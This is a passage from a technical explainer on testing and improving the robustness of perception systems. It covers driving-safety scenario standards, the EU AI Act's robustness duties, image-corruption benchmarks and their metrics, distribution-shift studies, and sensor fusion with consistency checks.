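The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they are hazardous. Known scenarios include an adult crossing the road in daylight, which is normally harmless, and a child crossing in thick fog, which is hazardous. Any example of an unknown scenario must be one that has since been discovered, such as a Tesla system mistaking the moon for a traffic light.

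| Group | What developers do about it |
|---|---|
| Known, not hazardous | Check that it stays harmless when the design changes |
| Known, hazardous | Change the design or restrict its use, then test the listed scenarios and evaluate the remaining risk |
| Unknown, hazardous | Search with broad testing, such as long drives or random simulation, and show statistically that the remaining risk is low |
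| Unknown, not hazardous | The same search finds these and moves them to the known group |

The bottom two rows share one activity because testers can't tell which kind of unknown scenario they will find. Only the hazardous group has to shrink for the car to become safer. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) interprets the standard as requiring developers to evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly but letting them rely on statistics for the unknown ones. Developers can therefore estimate how often unknown scenarios still occur without knowing what they will be. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no way to measure how many hazardous scenarios are left.

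*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios* also warns against treating scenarios and triggering conditions as independent. Suppose low sun dazzles the camera during 2% of driving time, and children are walking to school during 1%. If the two were independent, they would coincide during 0.02% of driving time. But both occur on winter mornings. If the sun dazzles the camera for a fifth of the time children are walking to school, the two coincide during 0.2% of driving time, which is ten times as often.

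### Requirements for what nobody foresaw

All these methods start from a list, but *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) acknowledges that developers can't list every conceivable driving situation.

The usual reply is that developers can specify how a car must respond to circumstances they have not listed. They can require it to slow down, alert the driver and stop in a safe place whenever its detections become unreliable for any reason. People who did not write the list can test whether the car meets this requirement in situations they choose.

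On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. The rules require manufacturers to present a safety case, an overall argument that their systems are safe, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The January draft required a system to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, even in situations nobody had listed. According to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict tests with pass marks.

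This reply only partly succeeds because an unforeseen situation can look familiar to the system, as with the moon. The requirement should therefore also state how often the car must recognise unfamiliar test scenes. It should limit unnecessary responses too, since a car that stops on a fast road for a harmless balloon creates a new danger.

General duties are also harder to check. Two engineers can agree on whether a detector found 98% of pedestrians at a visibility of 200 metres, but they may disagree about what a careful driver would have done. A good specification needs precise limits for the conditions it lists and a general duty for those it does not.

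### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act mostly sets general duties. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Developers may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning in use, developers must reduce the risk that its biased outputs distort its later inputs.

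Article 15 sets no severity ranges or maximum acceptable loss. Tamponi and colleagues criticise the lack of metrics and thresholds, and Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in the same provisions. One law could hardly set the same threshold for both exam grading and medical scans, so the Act leaves the details to technical standards. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general standards will be specific enough and propose additional standards for each field of use.

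The high-risk duties don't apply yet, partly because the standards are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from the general starting date of 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as diagnostic devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. A system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

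The crossing camera is an exception because the Act's high-risk requirements don't apply directly to products covered by certain EU laws, including those on motor vehicles. Article 15 can therefore apply to the camera only through the vehicle rules. The Omnibus moved machinery into the same group, but it also required the Commission to add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

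## Testing under noise, clutter and unfamiliar conditions

The developers of the crossing camera can test whether it meets their requirements in two ways. They can deliberately degrade ordinary pictures, which lets them choose the type and strength of every disturbance. They can also collect pictures from towns and seasons absent from the camera's training data, where the conditions are real but uncontrolled. They need both tests because models that cope well with artificial degradation have often done no better than others when real conditions changed.

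### Artificial corruptions

A corruption is a defined degradation of an input, such as blur or added noise. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known set of corruptions for images. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions, at five severities each, to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A model has to classify all 75 degraded versions of each photograph.

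| Group | Corruptions | Example of a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, or errors in stored bits |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | A camera that moves quickly |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Ice crystals on the lens |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Enlarging a low-resolution picture |

Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for instance, often hides an object that a change in brightness would leave visible. To put them on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's error rates by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. If E(s) is the percentage of pictures that a model gets wrong at severity s, then for each corruption:

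corruption error = (sum of the model's E(s) over the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's E(s) over the five severities)

Another measure first subtracts each model's error on clean pictures:

relative corruption error = (sum of the model's E(s) − E(clean)) / (sum of AlexNet's E(s) − E(clean))

The figures below are invented to show how the two measures work (arithmetic).

| | Clean error | Errors at severities 1 to 5 | Sum of errors | Sum of increases over clean |
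|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 24% | 30, 35, 45, 55, 70 | 235 | 115 |
| Baseline | 43% | 60, 68, 78, 88, 96 | 390 | 175 |

The corruption error is 235/390, or 0.60, so the model makes 60% as many errors as the baseline on these degraded pictures. This is the figure to use when choosing between two models for a foggy town. The relative corruption error is 115/175, or 0.66, and compares the increases in error caused by the corruption, which average 23 points for the model and 35 points for the baseline.

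The relative figure can mislead on its own. If the developers reduce the model's clean error from 24% to 10% while its errors on corrupted pictures stay the same, the model has improved, but its relative corruption error rises to 1.06. A program that gets every picture wrong, clean or corrupted, has a relative corruption error of 0, which looks perfect.

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, a much deeper network from 2015, the error rate on clean pictures fell from 43.5% to 23.9%. The average corruption error over all 15 corruptions, which is 100% for AlexNet by definition, fell to 76.7%. But Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible change in relative corruption error over this period. Newer networks made fewer errors on corrupted pictures mainly because they made fewer errors on all pictures.

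The average also hides large differences between corruptions. ResNet-50's error is 55% of AlexNet's on clean images, 57% under brightness changes and 89% under frosted glass blur, so it keeps nearly all of its lead in the first corruption and loses most of it in the second. The average weights all corruptions equally, whereas images from a warehouse camera will have motion blur every day but never snow. The camera's developers should look at the individual corruptions and weight them by how often they expect each one.

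A model's answer can also change when an image changes too slightly to count as damaged. To measure this, Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-P, which turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 slightly different frames. In one sequence, the picture shifts sideways one pixel at a time. The flip probability is the share of steps at which the model's answer changes, so 3 changes in 30 steps give a flip probability of 10%. A self-driving car that classifies an object as a pedestrian in one frame and a lamp post in the next may brake erratically, even if it is usually right. A low flip probability doesn't show that a model is accurate, because a model that gives every frame the same wrong label has a flip probability of zero.

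Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test's 15 corruptions and ask researchers who do so to disclose it. Earlier studies had found that a network trained on one type of blur did not necessarily handle other types. Training on the test's corruptions could therefore raise a model's score without making it more robust to others.

### Corrupted pictures and current models

ImageNet-C tests programs that only name the object in a picture, but many current systems also answer questions about pictures. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 publicly downloadable vision-language models of this kind. It used 42 corruptions at three severities and 7 changes that have no severity levels, such as turning the picture upside down, for a total of 133 conditions. The models answered 869 questions from MMBench, which mostly depend on what the picture shows, and 532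 from MMMU-Pro, which require specialist knowledge and reasoning. The main results come from nine models that answered without a long chain of reasoning.

| Change to the picture | Average loss of accuracy on MMBench, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Severe darkening | 1.6 |
| Mild frosted-glass blur | 8.1 |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 |
| Upside down | 10.3 |

Resizing and stretching caused the largest losses, up to 34 points for one model. Mild frosted-glass blur, which a person would hardly notice, did more harm than either severe darkening or severe frosted-glass blur. Saxena and colleagues hypothesize that such distortions disturb the small patches into which these models divide a picture.

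Testers who check only the worst fog could be wrong to assume that lighter fog is safe. The requirement for the crossing camera set a limit for each range of visibility, and each range needs its own tests.

Some of the losses may come from the test rather than the models, because Saxena and colleagues changed the pictures but kept the questions and correct answers fixed. Mirroring a picture changes the correct answer to a question about the object on the left, and inverting the colours changes the correct answer to a question about the colour of a car. The results for blur and noise don't have this problem, since those corruptions don't change the correct answers.

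The team also measured how much the pictures helped by asking the same questions without them. The pictures raised accuracy by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench, but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. One model, Qwen3-VL-4B, answered 31.5% of the MMMU-Pro questions correctly with clean pictures and 24.4% with none. Corrupting the pictures can't do much harm on a test that a model answers largely from the text, which is the same weakness Asadi and colleagues exposed when they asked chatbots about missing pictures. A model can therefore appear robust on such a test while barely using the pictures.

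Saxena and colleagues therefore divide the loss from a corruption by the benefit of having the picture. They call the result relative corruption error, but it differs from the ImageNet-C measure of the same name. Severe enlargement removed 65.6% of the pictures' benefit on MMBench. A figure above 100% means that the model did worse with the corrupted picture than with no picture, as Qwen3-VL-4B did in two MMMU-Pro conditions. However, the pictures helped that model with only about 38 of the 532 questions, so a few lucky guesses could change the percentage substantially.

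Larger models weren't reliably more robust, and model family mattered more than size. Saxena and colleagues counted how many of the 133 conditions reduced a model's MMBench accuracy by more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. The share was 3.8% for both the smallest and the largest Qwen3-VL model, compared with 9.8% for the smallest InternVL3.5 model and 9.0% for the largest.

### Measuring change inside the model

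Tests like these need pictures with known answers, which are expensive to produce for a new use. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead examines how altering a picture changes its embedding, the list of numbers a model uses to represent it. The paper covers six vision foundation models, general-purpose programs that produce embeddings for other programs to use in tasks such as classifying pictures or estimating distances. If compressing a photograph changes its embedding a lot, those other programs are likely to perform worse.

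The team scaled every embedding to length 1, so that all of them lie on the surface of a sphere of radius 1. For each photograph, they made several versions of one corruption and measured how far the embeddings spread. One measure uses the smallest cosine similarity between any two embeddings, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite:

spread = (1 − smallest cosine similarity) / 2

The other measure, DivergenceRadius, is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings. Suppose three versions of a photograph give embeddings that point in evenly spaced directions around a circle. The ball then has the maximum radius of 1. But any two of the embeddings are 120 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.5, so the first measure gives only 0.75. Liu and colleagues prefer the radius for this reason, although such extreme cases did not occur in their tests.

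They then checked whether spread predicts errors. They used two classifiers, one built on CLIP from OpenAI and one on DINOv2 from Meta.

| Condition (average over severities) | CLIP classifier, ImageNet | DINOv2 classifier, ImageNet | CLIP classifier, food photographs | DINOv2 classifier, food photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 68.4% | 86.6% | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| Contrast | 67.3% | 86.4% | 90.9% | 91.8% |
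| Frost | 61.4% | 83.6% | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Frosted glass | 59.0% | 82.9% | 82.9% | 87.3% |

Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the spread grew. A developer could therefore fit the line on labelled pictures, then measure the spread on unlabelled pictures from a new site to get an early warning of lower accuracy. This only works for models that are already useful, because a model that gave every picture the same embedding would have a spread of 0 but could not distinguish one kind of object from another.

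Here too, model size had no consistent effect. Larger CLIP models were generally less stable than smaller ones, while the larger DINOv2 model was more stable. CLIP dates from 2021 and DINOv2 from 2023, but other systems still build on them.

### Clutter in pictures and text

Most corruption tests cover clutter poorly, since adding fog or noise to a picture does not add other objects. *RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 vision-language models on about 7,200 examples of scenes a robot might encounter. The examples cover 16 physical difficulties, including glare, transparent objects and clutter. Some come from existing collections, some are new photographs, and some are ordinary pictures edited to add a difficulty. The models answered multiple-choice questions or pointed to an object.

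| Model | All difficulties | Cluttered layout | Stacked objects | Partly hidden objects | Target blends into background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 58.1% | 45.8% | 27.1% | 69.1% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.2% | 33.1% | 21.8% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Gemini-3.1 | 44.8% | 31.1% | 27.3% | 58.7% | 51.8% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 29.9% | 19.8% | 12.0% | 42.7% | 41.7% |

On cluttered scenes, all 16 models scored below their own averages, and the best result was 45.8%. Stacked objects were harder still, while backgrounds that resembled the target were less difficult.

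Clutter may not be harder for these models than camouflage, even though they did worse on it, because the two were tested with different pictures and possibly a different mix of tasks. Some tasks were also marked very strictly. For part of the pointing score, a model had to draw a box around the target that overlapped the correct box by at least 0.95, measured as the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover. If the correct box is 100 pixels square and the model's box is the same size but 3 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 9,700/10,300, or 0.94, and the answer fails, though it would probably be accurate enough for a robot hand to find a cup.

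Wu and colleagues also limited answers to 64 tokens, a few dozen words, which leaves little room for reasoning. The scores of GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1 may therefore understate how well those models perform when allowed to reason at greater length.

A fairer comparison uses the same scene and question before and after adding a difficulty. Wu and colleagues did this for the edited pictures. Accuracy fell from 64.3% to 40.1% for the Qwen3.6 models, but only from 10.0% to 9.9% for the InternVL3.5 models. The InternVL3.5 models' accuracy fell less because it was already so low, not because they were more robust. These results pool all the difficulties, so they don't show how much of the fall was due to clutter.

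To measure the effect of clutter alone, testers could photograph a mug on an empty table and then add 5, 10 and 20 objects without moving the mug or the lamp. They should also vary the type of object, because two other mugs, which resemble the target, may cause more errors than twenty spoons.

Written questions can be cluttered too. In the 2025 conference paper *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause to school arithmetic problems that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. A problem about counting kiwis, for example, might mention that five of them were smaller than average. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, partly because some models subtracted the small kiwis. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, also from 2025, Rajeev and colleagues added a remark that didn't even seem relevant, that cats sleep for most of their lives. This more than doubled a model's chance of getting a mathematics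 problem wrong.

The remark about cats came from an automated search for sentences that cause errors, so it shows how bad a distraction can be rather than the effect of a typical one. The kiwi problems are closer to ordinary clutter, since real emails and medical notes contain many true but irrelevant numbers. Newer models have since replaced those used in both studies, so the rates are out of date. Testers can still easily repeat the method by adding irrelevant sentences to questions with known answers and counting how many of the model's answers change.

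### When several things change at once

The RoboSense Challenge, a competition held with a robotics conference in 2025, tested robots and cars under changes in weather, sensors and surroundings. It attracted 143 teams from 85 institutions. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for five tasks, each with its own scoring scale. The organisers supplied the baseline system.

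| Task | What changes | Baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about a driving scene | Picture quality | 43.5% | 61.0% |
| Move through a building among people | Layout, crowds and blocked views | 62.5% | 70.2% |
| Detect objects with lidar, a laser scanner | Position of the scanner on the car | 60.5% | 78.4% |
| Find an aerial picture from a description | Places and viewpoints | 37.3% | 49.8% |
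| Detect objects with a scanner on a robot dog | Training data come from cars | Reported inconsistently | 58.5% |

The gains are large, but not all of them reflect greater robustness. In the driving task, the baseline was a model with 7 billion parameters, and two of the winning teams used one with 72 billion. The overall scores also hide some losses. In the final round, the first-place team identified the type of corruption correctly every time and described objects much better than the baseline, but it scored 53.1% on multiple-choice questions about what was in the scene, compared with the baseline's 78.6%.

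The scoring of the indoor task illustrates how the choice of measure affects what a test rewards:

total = 0.4 × success rate + 0.3 × path efficiency + 0.3 × share of time at least half a metre from everyone

This formula doesn't include collisions with people, although the organisers recorded them. The winning robot had a total score of 70.2%, even though it collided with someone in 32.4% of its simulated runs. The baseline did so in 39.2%. A safety requirement would have set a separate limit on collisions, as the crossing camera's requirement does for missed pedestrians.

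Most of the tests described so far apply one corruption at a time. Kong and colleagues point out that real changes often occur at the same time, for example when a robot moves to a new viewpoint while its sensor is deteriorating. They call this a major open challenge and want future tests to combine the changes.

Such tests can miss losses that arise only when conditions combine. To take invented figures, suppose a camera detects 99.5% of pedestrians in good conditions, 98% in fog and 98.5% at night. If the losses added up, it would detect 97% on a foggy night. But because headlights reflect off fog, it might detect only 88%. Separate tests in fog and at night would not reveal the extra 9 points of loss, however many were run. The sixteen pairwise tests described in the previous section would include this combination.

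### Testing on real changes

Software can produce only some of the changes a system will meet. It can blur a picture of a kitchen, but it can't easily change the picture to show a kitchen in another country, with different pans. So researchers also collect data in new conditions.

Even small changes in test data can lower a model's accuracy. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues tested models on ImageNetV2, a new test set they made by following the original ImageNet collectors' procedure as closely as they could. Models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new pictures. The models that did best on the old test generally also did best on the new one, which suggests that researchers hadn't simply tuned their models to the old pictures. The new pictures were probably a little harder, though nobody intended this.

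WILDS (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) collects ten datasets with larger changes between training and test data, of the kind that occur in practice. In one, a model is trained to detect tumours in microscope images of tissue from three hospitals, then tested on images from another hospital. With standard training, accuracy was 93.2% on new images from the three training hospitals and 70.3% on images from the other. In another dataset, models that identify wild animals in pictures from automatic cameras did much worse on pictures from cameras in new places.

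A test finds such failures only if whole sites are kept out of the training data. Developers commonly set aside a random fifth of their pictures for testing. If the pictures come from five hospitals, every hospital then appears in both the training and test data, and a model that has learned each hospital's stain colours will score well. Holding out one complete hospital removes this advantage. Similarly, developers of a fraud detector should train it on data up to the end of June and test it on data from July onwards, because a random split would let the model learn from July's frauds before predicting June's.

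Testers should count sites as well as pictures. Suppose a developer holds out each of five hospitals in turn and gets accuracies of 93%, 92%, 91%, 92% and 70%. The average is 87.6%, but four hospitals did better than that and one did much worse. A hospital considering the system needs to know that one site in five had a serious problem, and ten thousand more pictures from the other four wouldn't change that. Five sites are too few to estimate how often such problems occur.

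### Effective robustness

More accurate models usually do better on the standard test and on changed conditions too. This makes it hard to tell whether a new method has made a model more robust or merely better in general. In 2020, Taori and colleagues proposed a way to separate the two in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They plotted the accuracy of many ordinary models on a standard test against their accuracy under a shift, and fitted a curve. A model's effective robustness is its distance above that curve:

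effective robustness = accuracy under shift − accuracy under shift predicted from the standard test

Suppose the curve predicts that a model with 75% accuracy on the standard test will score 63% under shift, and that one with 81% will score 70%. Model A scores 81% on the standard test and 70% under shift, as predicted, so its effective robustness is 0. Model B scores 75% and 69%, which is 6 points above the prediction, and that difference is its effective robustness. A buyer should still choose A because it is more accurate in both conditions, but B is worth studying. Something in its design or training protects it from the shift, and a version of A with the same protection might be better than either.

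Taori and colleagues applied this measure to 204 ImageNet models in 213 artificial and natural test conditions. They found that robustness to artificial corruptions often carried over little or not at all to natural shifts. Most methods designed to increase robustness gave no effective robustness on the natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several cases but left most of the gap.

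One likely reason is that the two kinds of test change different things. Adding noise to a photograph of a chair alters the pixels but leaves the chair, its pose and the background unchanged. In a natural shift, the image may be free of noise but show an unfamiliar model of chair lying on its side in a garage. Learning to ignore noise does not teach a network to recognize that chair.

Later work has qualified the finding. In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021), Hendrycks and colleagues found that training on artificially altered pictures helped with some natural shifts, such as from photographs to drawings and other renditions, but not with others, such as a change of country. They concluded that researchers should test many shifts, since no single method helped with all of them.

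CLIP seemed to offer a stronger counterexample. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, and in 2021 Radford and colleagues compared it with a standard ResNet trained on ImageNet. Both recognised 76.2% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and rooms, CLIP scored 72.3% and the ResNet 32.6%. Because their standard accuracies are equal, the curve predicts the same ObjectNet score for both, so the whole 39.7-point gap is a difference in effective robustness.

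In 2022, Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's greater robustness mainly to the variety of its training data, not to its use of language. In 2023, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues questioned the comparison, because the ResNet was trained on images like those in the ImageNet test, while CLIP was trained on internet data, which include plenty of drawings and untidy rooms. When they also considered accuracy on tests that resembled the internet data, most of CLIP's extra robustness disappeared. On this view, CLIP's training data had covered more of the test conditions, which is valuable to a user but does not show that CLIP can cope with unforeseen ones.

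Robustness can also fail to carry over in the opposite direction. Liu and colleagues found that a CLIP classifier lost 9.4 points under frosted-glass blur, a corruption that is easy to simulate. A developer who has tested a model on photographs from ten countries therefore still needs to test it on degraded images, such as those taken through a dirty lens.

A model's accuracy on standard test data isn't always a reliable guide to its accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues found a strong relation between the two in many datasets, but a much weaker one for the WILDS tumour images and some artificial corruptions. Two tumour-detection models with the same standard accuracy can therefore perform very differently at a new hospital, and only a test with data from new hospitals can show which is better.

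### Why theory offers no guarantee

It would be convenient to calculate a model's error in new conditions from its error in old ones. In *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), Ben-David and colleagues proved a limit on how bad the new error can be. In simplified form:

new error ≤ old error + ½d + λ

The term d measures how differently the inputs are distributed in the two conditions. More exactly, ½d is the largest difference between the two conditions in how often a pair of permitted rules disagrees. The term λ (lambda) is the lowest sum of errors in the old and new conditions that a single permitted rule can achieve. It is small if one rule works well in both conditions.

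For the bearing sensor that slipped by 1, the old rule, with its threshold at 0, is wrong 15.9% of the time in the old conditions. Two thresholds give different answers only for readings between them, so ½d is the largest change, from the old conditions to the new, in the share of readings within any interval, which is 24.2%. The best compromise is a threshold of 0.5, which is wrong 18.8% of the time in each condition, so λ is 37.5%. The three terms add up to 77.6%.

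The actual new error was 26.1%, so the bound holds, but it is no help to an engineer, since tossing a coin would give an error of 50%.

A more serious problem is that nobody can calculate λ without knowing the correct answers in the new conditions. Suppose the factory switches to a different type of bearing, for which healthy ones average +1 and worn ones −1. Healthy and worn bearings are still equally common, so the overall distribution of readings is the same as before and d is 0. An engineer who monitors the readings sees no change. But the old rule now errs 84.1% of the time, and λ is 100%, because any threshold's error rates on the old and new bearings add up to 100%.

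Unlabelled data from the new site can help estimate d, but it can't rule out this case. To get a guarantee, the engineer must assume something about the new conditions, for example that worn bearings still give higher readings than healthy ones. Knowledge of how bearings wear may justify the assumption, and checking a few dozen bearings by hand can test it. If the new conditions don't exist yet, the engineer has no readings from which to estimate d. Developers therefore can't replace tests in new places with a formula, and a good result in one new place doesn't guarantee a good result in the next.

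### Unfamiliar tasks

All these tests change the inputs but keep the task the same, such as finding tumours or pedestrians in stranger pictures. A system may also face a new task. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, places an AI model in small, game-like environments without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal by trying out actions, and then reach the goal. People can solve all the environments.

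When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, the common software the foundation uses to compare models. This rapid progress in learning unfamiliar rules matters for a robot that must operate a machine nobody has described to it.

The score does not measure how well a model tolerates noisy input, because the environments give the model exact information. Each square on the screen is clearly red or blue, for example. A model could work out every rule and still fail if a faulty camera misreported one square in fifty. Testers could measure this tolerance by running the same environments with and without a few squares changed at random, then comparing the scores.

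## Improving the signal with sensors, fusion and active sensing

When noise has destroyed information, as with the bearing sensor, engineers have to give the model better input. They can repeat the measurement, combine several sensors, or move a sensor to a place where it works better.

### Repeating a measurement

Independent noise differs from one reading to the next, so it partly cancels in an average. The variances of independent errors add, so the sum of n readings has n times the noise variance of one reading. Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n². The average therefore has a noise variance of:

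(n × variance of one reading) / n² = variance of one reading / n

The deteriorating bearing sensor added noise of variance 3, so the average of four readings of the same bearing has noise of variance 0.75. Suppose the original variance of 1 within each class comes from real differences between bearings, which repetition can't reduce. The total is then 1.75, and the error drops from 30.9% to 22.5%. Sixteen readings lower it to 17.9%, and no number of readings gets it below the original 15.9%. (The figures here and in the next two subsections are arithmetic.)

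Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the readings share. If a sensor has slipped and reads 1 unit too high, the average of a thousand readings is also 1 unit too high.

Clutter often falls between these two cases. Suppose a nearby pump causes half of the noise variance, and its hum hardly changes during the four readings. Averaging the readings leaves the pump's share at about 1.5 and reduces the other 1.5 to 0.375, for a total of about 1.875. An engineer who assumes independent noise would calculate 0.75 and think the average much more precise than it is. Spacing the readings further apart would help if the pump switches on and off.

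Repetition also takes time. At ten pictures a second, a camera takes its fourth picture 0.3 seconds after its first, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres in that time. The software must correct for the movement before it averages the pictures, and a pedestrian may move unpredictably.

### Combining two sensors

Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate. Suppose a camera measures the distance to a pedestrian as 50 metres, with an error variance of 4, and a radar measures it as 48 metres, with a variance of 1. Both sensors are unbiased, and their errors are independent.

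A plain average gives 49 metres with a variance of (4 + 1)/4 = 1.25, which is worse than using the radar alone. The more precise sensor should count for more. If the camera gets weight w and the radar gets 1 − w, the variance of the result is:

variance = w² × 4 + (1 − w)² × 1

The best weight is where the slope of this expression is zero:

8w − 2(1 − w) = 0, so w = 0.2

Inverse-variance fusion weights each sensor in proportion to 1 divided by its variance. Here the estimate is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 48 = 48.4 metres, and its variance is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8. Although the camera is the less precise sensor, including it lowers the variance slightly.

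If fog makes the camera read 70 metres while the software still assigns it a variance of 4, the estimate becomes 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 48 = 52.4 metres. If the radar is right, the estimate overstates the available braking distance by 4.4 metres. The calculated variance is still 0.8, because its formula uses only the stated variances and so doesn't change however much the two readings disagree.

The error comes from the stated variance, which does not account for the fog. If the software used the camera's actual variance in fog, 400, it would give the camera a weight of 1/401 and estimate 48.05 metres.

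### Checking whether the sensors agree

Software can catch this fault by comparing the disagreement with what the stated variances allow. The difference between two independent readings has a variance equal to the sum of theirs, here 4 + 1 = 5. The check squares the difference and divides by that sum:

- in clear weather, (50 − 48)² / 5 = 0.8
- in fog, (70 − 48)² / 5 = 96.8

If both sensors work as stated and their errors follow a bell curve, the result exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. (This limit is 1.96 squared, because 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre.) The results for the clear-weather readings are well below the limit, and those for the foggy ones are far above it.

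A limit of 3.84 would cause too many false alarms in a car. At ten comparisons a second, a false alarm rate of 5% means one every two seconds on average. Raising the limit to 10.83 reduces this to about one every 100 seconds, but it also lets disagreements of up to 7.4 metres pass, compared with 4.4 metres before. Engineers can also require several failures in a row before the system gives a warning, but the warning then comes later.

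The check doesn't show which sensor is wrong, because it squares the 22-metre difference and so gives the same result whether the camera reads too far or the radar too near. A third source can identify the faulty sensor. If a lidar reads 48.5 metres with a variance of 0.25, it agrees with the radar (the check gives 0.2) but not with the camera (108.8). The software's last estimate can also serve as the third source, because a pedestrian who was 50 metres away a tenth of a second ago can't now be 70 metres away.

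A majority of sensors can still be wrong. Thick fog may disturb both the camera and the lidar, and if they err in the same direction, they will outvote a correct radar. In clutter, each sensor may correctly measure a different object. If the radar measures a pedestrian at 48 metres and the camera a van at 70, the fused estimate of 52.4 metres matches neither.

### Fusion that a network learns

A driving system usually has to find every car and pedestrian in images from several cameras and a cloud of points from a lidar. *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) describes the main ways neural networks combine camera and lidar data. Some networks attach image information to individual lidar points, which requires precise alignment of the sensors. Others convert both inputs into a shared map seen from above. A third group starts with candidate objects and gathers evidence for each from both sensors.

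Cameras show what an object looks like, and lidar measures where it is. A network learns how to combine the two sensors from training data in which both usually work. Most such networks combine them in the same way in all conditions. They can therefore fail like the formula with the outdated variance, but they have no stated variance for an engineer to correct.

*Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) measures how badly existing networks fail when the data from one type of sensor at a time is damaged. The tests use nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes recorded with six cameras and a lidar. The paper also introduces an add-on of 3.3 million parameters that corrects the shared map before the detector uses it. The table gives mean average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding objects in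 the right place and penalises false alarms.

| Condition | BEVFusion | BEVFusion with add-on | UniBEV | UniBEV with add-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 69.2 | 69.5 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Most lidar beams missing | 12.1 | 17.5 | 25.6 | 33.8 |
| Lidar blind over a quarter of the circle | 54.7 | 56.9 | 56.5 | 60.7 |
| Lidar misaligned by 2 degrees and 20 cm | 46.8 | 47.5 | 48.0 | 52.9 |
| Low light | 58.8 | 63.2 | 55.4 | 58.9 |
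| All six cameras missing | 62.6 | 63.8 | 56.7 | 58.4 |

BEVFusion lost only 6.6 points without any cameras, but 57.1 points when most of the lidar's beams were missing, even though all six cameras were working perfectly. (The paper gives the number of remaining beams as 4 in one place and 8 in another.) PETR, a detector that uses only cameras, scores 37.0 on the undamaged scenes according to Zhao and colleagues, three times BEVFusion's score with a damaged lidar. A car with two kinds of sensor can thus do worse than a car with one if its software relies on the damaged sensor.

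The add-on first corrects for overall changes such as darkness. It then estimates how reliable each part of the map is and tries to restore what is missing from the unreliable parts. Its gains were modest, and 17.5 is still a poor score. Dong and colleagues also trained it on the same eight kinds of damage used in this test. In simulated fog, it raised BEVFusion's score from 54.1 to 67.9. Fog was not among the eight, but one of them put a haze over the picture, so fog wasn't wholly new to the add-on. The gains were 2.7 points in snow and 1.2 in strong sunlight.

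The team also drove a car with one camera and one lidar and, without further training, tested the detectors on 200 frames from it. The add-on raised BEVFusion's score from 32.9 to 35.3 by day and from 24.1 to 29.2 at night. The gains are encouraging, but 200 frames from a few drives by one car are a small sample. The scores are also about half those on nuScenes, partly because the car had one camera instead of six.

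### Choosing which sensor to believe

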